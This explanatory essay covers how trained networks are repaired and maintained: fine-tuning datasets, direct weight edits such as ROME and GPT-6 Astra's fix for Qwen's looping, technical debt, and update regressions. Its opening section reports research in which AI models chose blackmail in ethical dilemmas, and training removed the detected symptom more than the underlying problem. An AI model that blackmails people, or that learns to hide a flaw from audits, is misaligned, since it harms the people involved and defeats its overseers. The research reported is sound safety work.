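Training on good behaviour alone achieved surprisingly little, even though every example showed the right choice in almost the same situation. Replies that also explained the choice in ethical terms worked far better. Yet the models trained on these dilemmas did not improve on separate automated audits for bad behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the training had removed the symptom they used to detect the problem without doing much to fix the problem itself. Similarly, a programmer who hard-codes the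 expected answer to a failing test makes the test pass without fixing the bug.

In the examples in the table's last row, the person has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they resemble the test much less. They brought the rate down just as far with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on them also scored best on the audits for overall misbehaviour.

One of the team's comparisons suggests that varied, unfamiliar situations were of little use unless the replies in them were good. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no new data.

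Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped, although they were even less like the test. In one experiment they cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. These results all come from one company's work on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

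### How far a patch reaches

When a programmer changes the refund limit from 24 hours to 48, only refunds change. Changing a dataset has no such boundary, and its effects can go further than intended or not far enough. Betley's team changed a model's answers to questions about humanity with 6,000 examples of Python. Kutasov's team used more examples than that and barely changed the behaviour they were targeting.

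Part of the difference may come from how likely the model was to produce the examples before training on them. With the logarithmic loss, an example to which the network already gives probability p pushes its raw score up with a strength of 1 − p. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 percent of the dilemmas, so another example of good behaviour would push with a strength of only about 0.22. GPT-4o seldom put security flaws in its code unasked, so each of Betley's examples would push at nearly full strength. This estimate is crude, because a reply consists of hundreds of predicted words, and the strength of a push doesn't determine which other answers it affects.

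Still, two experiments with added instructions fit this view fairly well. Tan and colleagues added an instruction describing the assistant as malicious, which made bad examples less surprising, and the model generalised less from them. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before examples of good behaviour, which made the good behaviour more surprising, and report that training then reduced misbehaviour more. In both cases, a programmer controlled how widely the model generalised from the examples by changing a sentence that the finished model never receives in use.

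No one can yet calculate that reach in advance for a large model, so a repair team has to measure it. The two usual tests cover the reported fault and the old behaviour, but the team also needs to test related cases that neither the complaint nor the new examples included. For the garden cats, these could be cats in snow, on balconies and on beaches. If the sorter finds cats on lawns but still misses them in snow, the patch was too narrow. The test of old behaviour also has to be broad. Betley's team, for example, would have found nothing wrong if they had tested only the model's code.

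## Fixing a fault by editing the weights directly

The two-weight model that detects only sofas has the weights (0, 1), where the first is for ears and the second is for a sofa. Someone who knows this can fix the model without any new pictures by changing the weights to (1, 0). In 2017 Karpathy wrote that no human writes the weights of a real network, because a typical network has millions of them and coding in them directly "is kind of hard (I tried)". Typing them in by hand is still hard, but researchers later found ways to calculate certain useful changes, and in November 2026 several groups reported that language models could work out others.

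### Rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method, ROME, treats one layer of the network as a memory. The layer's weights, W, turn a list of numbers called a key into another list called a value. Here the key k* stands for the Eiffel Tower, and the value Wk* carries what the model has stored about it. The simplest change that stores a new value v* makes the layer's output for any key k equal to

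Wk + (v* − Wk*) × (k·k*) / (k*·k*)

The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key, so the output is v*, and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with k*, so the output stays the same. ROME uses a more refined change than this to disturb common keys less, but some overlap remains.

Overlap matters more as edits accumulate. If the overlap is 0.1, one edit shifts another subject's value by a tenth of the edit's size. If a hundred edits of the same size shift that value in random directions, the total shift is about 0.1 × √100 = 1 times the size of one edit, as much as a deliberate edit to that value would cause.

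Meng's team followed ROME with MEMIT, which stores thousands of facts at once, and tested it on models with up to 20 billion weights. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues used each method to make a series of edits, one after another. The models got worse at recalling earlier edits and at unrelated tasks, slowly at first and then abruptly. The overlap calculation explains the slow decline but not the collapse.

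Ordinary training has the same problem. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim (2026) added 10,000 facts in sequence to a small language model. After fine-tuning, the model recalled at most 36.3 percent of them, and its ability to predict text was ruined. A store outside the network answered 99.9 percent of the edited questions and left 98.2 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. A store that people can edit is probably the better place for facts that change often.

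ROME and MEMIT also require a person to know which fact to change. The photograph sorter's team can't look up "cats in gardens" this way, so they would first have to find out what is wrong.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a model from looping

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra do this kind of diagnosis. They use the term weight-space programming for reading a network's weights and changing them directly, without training. In their best-known experiment, Astra had to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. It could run Python code on the weights and had 50 forward passes, each a single run of the network on a batch of problems or texts. After Astra's edit, Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

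Qwen had been getting stuck. On 93 percent of the problems, it repeated the same few lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra composed eight short texts in four pairs. In each pair, one text makes progress on a problem, while the other starts from the same reasoning but goes round in circles.
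2. It ran them through Qwen and recorded the 1,024 numbers that each layer receives and adds to. The average for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones gives a direction, u, in which these numbers move when Qwen loops.
3. What a layer adds is a weighted sum of fixed columns of weights. For each column in two of the layers, Astra calculated how far it pushes in the direction u.
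4. It subtracted a multiple, α, of that push:

new column = column − α (u·column) u

With α = 1 the push disappears. With α = 6 a push of size a becomes −5a, so the column moves Qwen away from looping. Astra chose the columns and α by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to the two layers | Correct answers on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
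| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns that push most, α = 6 | 55% |

The random-direction control shows that an arbitrary change to the layers would not have helped. The final edit changed 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, for a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model. After the edit, only 33 percent of the MATH-500 answers reached the limit.

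As Takehi and colleagues acknowledge, the edit removed an obstacle but taught Qwen no mathematics. When they gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the model's score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that they ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes. With 25 passes instead of 50, its edit brought Qwen to 14.1 percent, so a second run with 50 might have produced a quite different score.

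### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

Astra took about 15 minutes to find the direction u and about eight hours to choose which columns to change and by how much. Barry replaced the second step with a linear program, which finds the best values under linear limits. He solved for the smallest change that pushes looping text away from u and barely affects productive text. Each calculation took about a minute, and his edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's.

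Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it runs. They add that Astra's prompt had named looping as a possible problem. But they credit Astra with one good idea, finding the direction with short invented texts instead of Qwen's real answers. Barry's results support this, since his edit scored 51.7 percent with Astra's direction and 47.8 percent with one calculated from real answers.

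The original experiment had no comparison with training. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, added one by fine-tuning between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. Fifty examples were enough, and training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. An even simpler remedy is to leave off Qwen's "thinking" mode, the only mode in which it writes out long reasoning. Its makers leave this mode off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports someone's re-run of the unedited model with that mode off.

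| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit | 48.1% | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit, tested again | 52.1% | Syed |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7% | Barry |
| A small share of the weights fine-tuned | about 45.6% | Syed |
| Astra's edit and fine-tuning at half strength | 62.2% | Syed |
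| Unedited, thinking off | 44–52% | Novaknown |

The result in the last row is second-hand, but it fits the diagnosis, because a model that doesn't write long reasoning has fewer chances to get stuck in it. A user who only wanted better answers could have changed one setting. Syed's trained version also did better than Astra's edit when answers had to be short, scoring 39.5 percent against 6.7 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens. With the full limit, combining the two did best and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone, so they didn't just fix the same problem in different ways.

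A language model may not be needed to compute the edits once someone knows what to correct. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) computed edits with fixed formulas from linear algebra and scored 81 on one set of editing tasks, compared with 76 for the best published language model.

### Reading and writing weights without tools

Astra repaired Qwen by writing code and running the model, much as an engineer would. Honnibal (2026) sorted all the experiments by method in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. The only networks Astra worked on from the raw numbers, without tools, were of three kinds and had 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

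The best of these experiments involved a controller for a simulated car that has to back up before it jumps over a strip. The trained controller failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read its weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5 percent of the weights in a single reply. The edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This is one task and one edit, but the difference is too large to be luck in the testing, and Karpathy found this kind of work hard.

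Astra also named the game that each of four networks had learned to play, but the researchers had labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", which made this easier. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses just three lines of Python to turn the first layer into a picture in which the weights for Breakout's paddle form a line along the bottom. A developer reading weights would most like to find hidden habits, such as a tendency to flatter users. Astra did badly on this harder task. Given only the weights of two small language models, it failed in all four attempts to pick out the one that someone had trained to flatter its users.

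Astra did better at writing new networks. For the game Breakout, it wrote one that averaged 517 points, while a network the researchers trained for 500 million steps averaged 25. Astra's networks did worse than the trained ones in two other games, narrowly in one. Maier notes that Astra first designed an ordinary program, which works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. Tracr does the same kind of translation by fixed rules.

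If a program already exists, there is little reason to turn it into weights. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games and asked them to write networks that could play new levels. With a fixed architecture, the best networks solved 56 percent of the attempts, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100 percent. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the few levels that the models had seen, solved 11 percent or less. But random changes to the written networks, as small as the first step of further training, removed most of their success. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to write a first version and improve it by training.

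### Forty-two networks with planted bugs

The Qwen repair is a single case. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such repairs succeed on 42 public networks that classify images, process language or speech, or do other tasks. The largest has 230 million weights. In each network, a language model had planted two or three bugs that change at most 3 percent of the weights.

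The bugs move numbers around or change their signs without deleting anything. Suppose one unit in the photograph sorter detects ears and another detects sofas, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. Swapping the two units along with their connections to the next layer doesn't change the output, but swapping the units without those connections makes the sorter respond to sofas instead of ears. Each layer still looks normal by itself, and only the match between them is wrong. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, misdirecting the outputs of six units in this way lowered accuracy from 98 to 63 percent.

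A second language model, the solver, then had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes to repair the network. It could not calculate gradients or train. Faro and colleagues scored the repair on examples that the solver had not seen:

recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified)

If the bugs lower a classifier's score from 71 percent to 12 percent and the repair raises it to 49 percent, the recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 63 percent. A recovery of 75 percent or more counts as solving the problem.

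| Solver | Average recovery | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |

Eleven of the problems were not solved by any of the 19 models. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, solved 30 or 31.

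The time limit limited many solvers' performance. On a subset of nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon's recovery rose from 25 to 83 percent with two hours, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 27 to 58 percent. The longer runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes, and Neon typically used 93, so some of the gain may come from the extra passes.

### Why solvers undid correct edits

The most common failure was undoing a correct edit. The bugs are designed to mask each other, so fixing only one recovers less than 20 percent of the loss. In one text classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both fixed the first of two bugs and saw no improvement. Fable undid its edit, but Astra kept its own because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, then found the second bug and solved the problem. Of the correct edits that solvers undid, 85 percent had produced no improvement.

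A programmer who fixes one of two errors in ordinary code may also find that the same test still fails, but can usually tell from the code that the fix was right. The solvers mostly had only the score to judge by, and it could also make a bad repair look good. Three of the weaker models often reached 75 percent on the examples they could see, but their repairs almost never scored that high on the hidden ones.

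Faro and colleagues conclude that finding the bugs is the easy part. Their evidence is a little weak, because the bugs were often spread over many layers. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a particular layer, that layer contained a bug 85 percent of the time, but a similar layer picked at random would have contained one 60 percent of the time.

The benchmark is also easier than ordinary repair in two ways. Each bug was exactly reversible, so a perfect network was always possible. A sorter that learned to look for sofas during training has no correct earlier version to recover from its weights. The solvers also had a target, because their instructions, which did not mention any tampering, gave the network's score and the much higher score of "another network with the same architecture". The sorter's team doesn't know how well a network of that size could recognise cats in gardens, so it can't tell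 from a score whether anything is left to repair.

### Adding a command with 257 weights

An edit can also give a network an ability it lacked. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a trained network's weights and calculate new ones. One of the networks had been trained on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training included "jump" as a command by itself but never as part of a longer command, and it got every longer command containing "jump" wrong.

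Claude received SCAN's grammar, 64 old commands and the single example of "jump". The program it wrote makes two changes:

1. It averages the numbers that stand for "walk", "look" and "run" in the network's first layer, and uses the result for "jump".
2. It writes a row of weights in the last layer so that the network can output the action of jumping.

The network could already translate commands to do something twice or while turning left, so it could now do the same with "jump". It translated 99.8 percent of the unseen commands exactly, and its results on the old commands did not change. The program altered 257 weights: 128 in each of the two steps, because the network uses 128 numbers for each word, and one more that is presumably a constant added to the output.

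For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the network on commands generated from the same grammar. It reached 99.6 percent, but training changed 152,718 weights, nearly 600 times as many as the edit did. This ratio is less important than it looks, because training normally adjusts every weight it is allowed to, and Syed's experiment with Qwen shows that training can work while changing far fewer. A small edit is valuable mainly because a person can understand it. In a second SCAN test, on the phrase "around right", training on generated commands reached 100 percent and the editing program reached 89.6.

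SCAN is also a favourable case. Its grammar gives the right answer to every command, so an ordinary program could do the whole task perfectly. And the missing word behaved just like three words the network knew. Another experiment started with only eight demonstrations. From these, Claude wrote a program that taught a simulated agent to pick up objects, and the agent's success rate rose from 0 to 98.4 percent.

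### Rerunning the program and copying its numbers

Two networks trained from different seeds can do the same job with their units in a different order. Suppose that in sorter A the first unit detects ears and the second detects sofas, and in sorter B the reverse. Setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero stops A from relying on sofas but makes B ignore ears. A program that first finds the unit that responds to sofas without cats, then sets its outgoing weight to zero, works on both.

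Li and colleagues tested this difference on image classifiers. One program made a classifier more accurate on pictures with random speckle (noise). It measures how noise shifts the network's internal numbers, finds units that are almost idle on clean pictures, and rewrites them to detect the shift and subtract it. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose by 32.7 percentage points. The researchers then ran the same program, without Claude, on five classifiers trained from other seeds, and it improved them by 27.6 to 30.5 points. In one, it put a correction in the third block of layers instead of the fourth.

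Adding the original changes to the other classifiers number by number eliminated the benefit. Across ten such programs, rerunning kept 83 to 110 percent of the original gain on average, while copying the numbers changed accuracy by between −1.4 and 0.0 points. Matching similar units before copying helped one program slightly and did not help the other. Copying worked between networks fine-tuned from the same starting model, where it kept 87 and 96 percent of the gain from rerunning. Subliminal learning similarly depends on a shared starting model.

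Rerunning the program also has limits. All of the networks had the same architecture, and the program needed 64 labelled noisy pictures and 64 clean ones for each.

### A readable patch in an unreadable network

Unlike the result of fine-tuning, the editing program is ordinary code that a team can read, comment and keep next to the network. For the agent that learned to pick up objects, Li and colleagues derived an explicit rule from the parts of the edit. The rule correctly predicted success or failure in all 2,000 test episodes.

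But a team that understands a patch still doesn't understand the rest of the network. Li and colleagues had another program that improved accuracy on low-contrast pictures. When they applied it after the noise program, it took over two units that were idle on clean pictures but now held the noise correction. Of 4,000 noisy test pictures, the network got 1,224 wrong that it had previously got right. Each program worked on its own. New contrast programs written for the already edited network avoided the occupied units and did little or no harm to the noise correction. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested language models on reading, repairing and writing weights, and concluded that the models still lacked the precision to patch networks without serious damage elsewhere.

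Goedecke compares such edits to changing a compiled binary by hand. He calls that an impressive trick, but writes that the best way to change a program is still to edit the source code and compile it, and the best way to change a network is to train it. Syed's quick repair of Qwen mostly supports this view. WeightCode's results support an exception when examples are scarce and old behaviour has to stay the same. With 64 noisy and 64 clean pictures, the editing program improved one classifier by 32.8 points after accounting for any loss on clean pictures, while the best of eight fine-tuning methods improved it by 22.8. Fine-tuning needed about 4,096 pictures of each kind to match the editing program. It also did slightly better with the small set if the team would accept a loss of about two points on clean pictures.

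For the photograph sorter, whether to edit the weights or add pictures depends on why it misses cats in gardens. If it detects the ears but gives more weight to the absence of a sofa, an edit might reduce the sofa's influence, as Astra reduced the push towards looping. If it has never learned what a cat looks like half hidden in grass, there may be nothing in the weights to strengthen, and the team needs pictures of such cats. Either way, the team has to run the same tests on garden cats, related cases and old behaviour.

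An edit also leaves the dataset unchanged, so the fault will probably return the next time the team trains the sorter from scratch. The team can then rerun the editing program and test the result again, or add the missing garden cats to the dataset.

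## Maintaining a trained network over years

If the photograph sorter succeeds, its team will retrain it many times. Owners buy phones with new cameras, people keep complaining about missed cats, and other programs on the phone start to depend on the sorter's answers. In 2017 Warden expected a trained network to need less upkeep than ordinary code.

### Warden's consolidated loan

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the extra work that quick choices create later. A programmer who types the same tax rate into six files saves an hour at first. The interest on that debt is the work of finding all six whenever the rate changes.

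Three years before Karpathy's essay, Sculley, Davydov and colleagues warned in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), that machine learning makes it "remarkably easy to incur massive ongoing maintenance costs". Warden, who also worked at Google, was responding to this paper. He agreed that trained models cause trouble when they sit deep inside stacks of other software, but he saw teams solve the problem by replacing the whole stack with one deep learning model. He compared this to "consolidating all your debts into a single loan with lower payments". He thought the teams gave up little control, because no single person had understood the old systems anyway. One of his readers asked whether this was "Software Engineering surrender".

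Consolidation does remove some technical debts. Suppose the sorter scores dark pictures 0.2 too low, and another team builds a night album with a small model that adds the 0.2 back. If the sorter's team fixes the fault, the night album gets worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls such a chain a correction cascade. One remedy it proposes, which is close to Warden's, is to teach the original model the correction and drop the extra model. Several other debts on its list come from inputs that engineers chose by hand and later forgot to remove, so a network that reads raw pixels has fewer of these debts.

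However, the model is a small part of the system. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code" that moves data in and out. Replacing the model with a better one leaves most of that code in place. Warden's point about control is also hasty, because engineers can look up one part of a system that nobody understands as a whole, as with the Linux kernel, and replace it without touching the rest.

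### Debts that a single model keeps

Replacing one part of a trained network is hard because of entanglement, which Sculley's team sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, the two-weight model of ears and sofas can be cut down to its ear input, x₁, with a weight of 1. If its developers add a second ear detector, x₂, that always agrees with the first, and retrain with both weights starting at zero, both end at 0.5, as they did in the original model. The weight on the old detector has halved, although nobody changed that detector. If the new one later breaks and outputs 0, a cat's score falls from 1 to 0.5.

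Running several networks together doesn't avoid this. Suppose three sorters vote on 100 pictures. Each gets ten wrong, but a different ten, so the majority is always right. Somebody then improves the third sorter until it makes only six mistakes, all on pictures that the first sorter also gets wrong. The vote now fails on those six, so improving one sorter has made the combined result worse.

A model has a data dependency when it relies on numbers that somebody else produces. Say the phone's camera team corrects a slight yellow tint. The pictures look better, but the sorter was trained on yellowish ones and may now make more mistakes. In ordinary code, a compiler reports an error if a programmer deletes a function that another file still uses. Few teams have a similar tool for data. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that changes its product numbers but keeps the old ones in the system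 to ease the transition. Some of the model's predictions still depend on those old numbers. When somebody tidies up the following year and deletes the code that fills them in, no warning appears that the model needs it.

Other programs can also depend on the sorter without its team knowing. Suppose the team that makes birthday slideshows finds the sorter's scores in a log file and picks every picture above 0.9. The sorter's next version makes fewer mistakes but gives lower scores, seldom above 0.85, and the slideshows come out empty. Sculley's team calls such a program an undeclared consumer. Restricting who can read the scores prevents the problem but makes a useful number harder to get.

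In a feedback loop, a model influences the data that it will later train on. The sorter fills an album called "Cats", owners remove the dogs they find there, and the team adds these corrections to the dataset. But owners rarely look for cats that the album left out, so the corrections teach the sorter about dogs and almost nothing about the cats it missed. After several rounds, the sorter may have become less likely to label any picture a cat. As one remedy, the phone could ask owners about a few pictures chosen at random, regardless of their scores.

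Some feedback loops run through two systems. On a shopping page, one model may choose the products and another the reviews. An improvement to either changes what people click on, and so changes the data for both. Neither team would find the cause in its own dataset.

Later researchers still use these categories. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and lists 31 kinds of debt, including undeclared consumers and feedback loops. In a second, conceptual paper, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), they expect the same debts to cause inconsistent memories and cascading failures where several AI agents work together, but they measure nothing. Warden and Sculley's team both reported what they had seen at Google, but neither published measurements, such as the hours engineers spent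 on maintenance before and after a change.

### What developers admit in their comments

Researchers can count one kind of technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers admit to in code comments, such as "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer". In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023) collected 318 machine learning projects and 318 other projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, all in Python. They used a text classifier to find these admissions among about 1.9 million comments.

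Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, repeated the analysis with the same classifier on 159 projects of each of three kinds. They added projects built around language models, and searched for these among projects started since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Measure | Language model projects | Machine learning projects | Ordinary projects |
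|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt (Bhatia and colleagues) | – | 1.87% | 0.92% |
| Share of comments that admit debt (Selvanayagam and colleagues) | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days that an admission stays in the code | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of admissions that developers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

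Both comparisons with ordinary software count against Warden's view. Machine learning projects admitted technical debt about twice as often in the earlier study and 1.27 times as often in the later one, and they began doing so much sooner. But their developers also removed it sooner, after a median of 401 days compared with 776 in ordinary projects.

Some technical debt is specific to language model projects, because they depend on other companies' models and libraries. One developer wrote "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3", referring to the program that splits text into tokens. The project's developers had to wait for Anthropic to release one or write a substitute.

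The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. When Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 comments the classifier had flagged in language model projects, they found that 44 percent admitted no debt. Bhatia and colleagues set aside 40 percent of their sample as false or too vague to classify. Both samples came from machine learning projects, so neither shows how often the classifier is wrong about ordinary software. If it wrongly flagged 32 percent of the comments in its ordinary software results and 44 percent in its language model results, the true share would be about 2.2 percent in both.

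The share for ordinary software also rose from 0.92 percent in one study to 3.23 percent in the other. Much of this increase probably comes from differences in which projects and comments each team counted, since programmers are unlikely to have become that much more careless.

The timings are weaker still, because they depend on the age of the projects. In machine learning projects, the median time before a file's first admission of debt was 10 days in the earlier study and 441 days when Selvanayagam's team measured it again in 2025. The team attributes the increase to developers having deleted or stabilized many experimental files in between. The paper gives a median of 1,144 days for files in language model projects, which the team collected in November 2025. A project started after November 2022 would not yet have existed for that long. The paper also finds that language model projects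 stay free of debt for 492 days, over twice as long as other machine learning projects, but this needs to be checked by comparing projects of the same age.

Even with perfect counts of these comments, we would learn little about the weights. If a sorter relies on sofas, no developer has written a comment admitting it, because nobody knows. Bhatia's team explicitly excluded debt in data and models from its study. The comments describe the other 95 percent of the system, which is worth knowing about but is the part most like ordinary software.

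The share of comments in which developers admit debt is also the wrong measure for Warden's argument. Suppose a team replaces a program that has 10,000 comments, 92 of them about debt, with a network whose supporting code has 1,000 comments. At 1.87 percent, about 19 of those are about debt. The share has doubled while the number of known problems has fallen by four-fifths. To test Warden's claim, researchers would have to record teams' work before and after such a replacement. These studies compared different projects.

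### When a better version fails old cases

In ordinary software, a regression is a fault that an update introduces in something that used to work. Networks have regressions too, and they can come with an update that improves the average. Suppose the sorter's team compares two versions on the same 1,000 test pictures:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
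| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90 to 93 percent. But the new version fails on 40 pictures that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied such changes in image classifiers, calls these negative flips, and the 70 improvements positive flips. The gain in accuracy is the difference between them:

gain = positive flip rate − negative flip rate = 7% − 4% = 3%

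Of the new version's 70 mistakes, 40 (57 percent) are negative flips, cases the old version got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses this proportion to compare updates, because a model that makes few mistakes can't have many negative flips. The proportion can't be calculated from the two versions' accuracies alone. With accuracies of 90 and 93 percent, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 70.

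Owners will notice the 40 more than the 70. Someone whose cat was never in the album is used to that, while someone whose cat disappears from it after an update will think the team broke something. Other programs may also have adapted to the old answers.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured negative flips in language networks. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Replacing BERT's base version with its large one, which has three times as many weights, raised accuracy from 90.76 to 91.11 percent. The negative flip rate was 2.82 percent, eight times the gain. On the 40,000 or so test pairs, about 1,270 answers went from wrong to right and about 1,130 went from right to wrong. These new errors made up nearly a third of the larger network's mistakes.

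Much of this may be unrelated to size. When the researchers changed only the random seed of the base version, 2.32 percent of the answers still flipped from right to wrong. A team that retrains its network every month could therefore be changing a few percent of its users' answers each time through random variation alone.

Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a penalty to the loss wherever the new network gets an example wrong that the old one got right, pulling the new network towards the old one's probabilities. Across seven tasks, this reduced negative flips in the move to the larger network from 4.57 to 2.91 percent on average. The other remedy trains five new networks and takes a majority vote, which reduced them to 3.63 percent. When only the seed changed, voting worked better, reducing negative flips from 4.31 to 1.90 percent. However, voting takes five times as much computation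 per answer, and neither remedy came close to eliminating negative flips.

Current language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. One question asks for the weekly income of a teacher who gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the result of counting one weekday instead of five. Another task asks for a program that counts the collisions when n cars drive one way and n cars drive towards them. The old model correctly used n × n, but the new one used n(n − 1)/2, which gives 3 collisions instead of 9 for three cars each way.

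The researchers picked those examples afterwards, but the counts show that such failures weren't isolated. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems. Depending on the pair of models, the old version had solved 43 to 125 of the problems in Sheng and Lu's main test, and the new version failed on 10 to 17 of these, which was at least 8 percent in every case. The rate may be lower in leading models, because the models tested are small by current standards and the researchers turned off Qwen3's thinking mode.

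Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer often helped. No single signal was best for every task or every pair of versions. They suggest sending risky questions back to the old model, but they tested this only as a proof of concept. A company that did this with the comparison method would have to keep both models running.

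### A maintenance routine

A team can't prevent all of these problems, but it can notice them early and undo them. The sorter's team needs a record of how it made each version, a fixed set of tests, a way to detect change after release, and a cautious way to introduce new versions.

*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) lists six things that a team may need to save to reproduce a result: the hardware, the operating system and installed packages, the source code, the settings, the training data and the trained weights. The data is usually the hardest to save. Ten thousand of the sorter's small pictures take up about 200 megabytes uncompressed, so saving a complete copy every week would take only about 10 gigabytes a year, but Tesla's million video clips would need far more storage. If an owner withdraws her photographs, the law may require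 the team to delete them from every saved dataset, and the team can then no longer reproduce the old networks exactly.

The record also needs to list problems with the data. In typical examples from Sculley and colleagues, a program recorded one input incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, and another input doesn't exist before 7 October. The settings that handle such exceptions can take up more lines than the code itself. They recommend that engineers review changes to settings as carefully as changes to code, and write each new configuration as a small change to the previous one, so that there are few changes to check when the next version goes wrong.

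The team tests every version on a fixed set of pictures that is never used for training. It should report the flips as well as the accuracy, because they also help show whether a gain is real. If the versions were equally good, each of the 110 pictures that exactly one of them gets right would be like a coin toss, and the difference between positive and negative flips would typically be around √110 ≈ 10. The actual difference is 30, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 pictures and a difference of 8, the team would have no good reason to impose an update on its users.

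The team can treat some pictures more strictly by keeping a list of cases it has already repaired, such as cats on lawns, and refusing to release a version that fails too many of them. This list grows with every complaint. The fixed test set must grow too, because a test from 2024 contains no pictures from a 2026 camera. When the team adds pictures to that set, it should first run the old version on them for comparison.

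After release, the team watches for drift, a gradual change that makes the training data a poor guide to current use. The inputs may change, as they do with a new camera. The right answers may also change, for example if the owners start wanting cartoon cats in the album. A simple check for changed inputs is to count how many pictures the sorter marks as cats. If it usually marks 10 percent, it should mark about 100 in a random 1,000. Chance alone will seldom move the count below 72 or above 128, so a count of 60 is a reason for somebody to look at the pictures.

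Sculley's team recommends a stronger form of this check, which compares the predicted labels with observed ones, and calls it surprisingly useful. It also warns that a model could pass by always predicting the average, whatever its input. The sorter could likewise miss twenty garden cats, mark twenty dogs as cats and leave the count unchanged. Splitting the count by type of phone or by indoor and outdoor pictures makes such errors less likely to cancel out. Detecting a change in people's idea of the right answer requires fresh labels.

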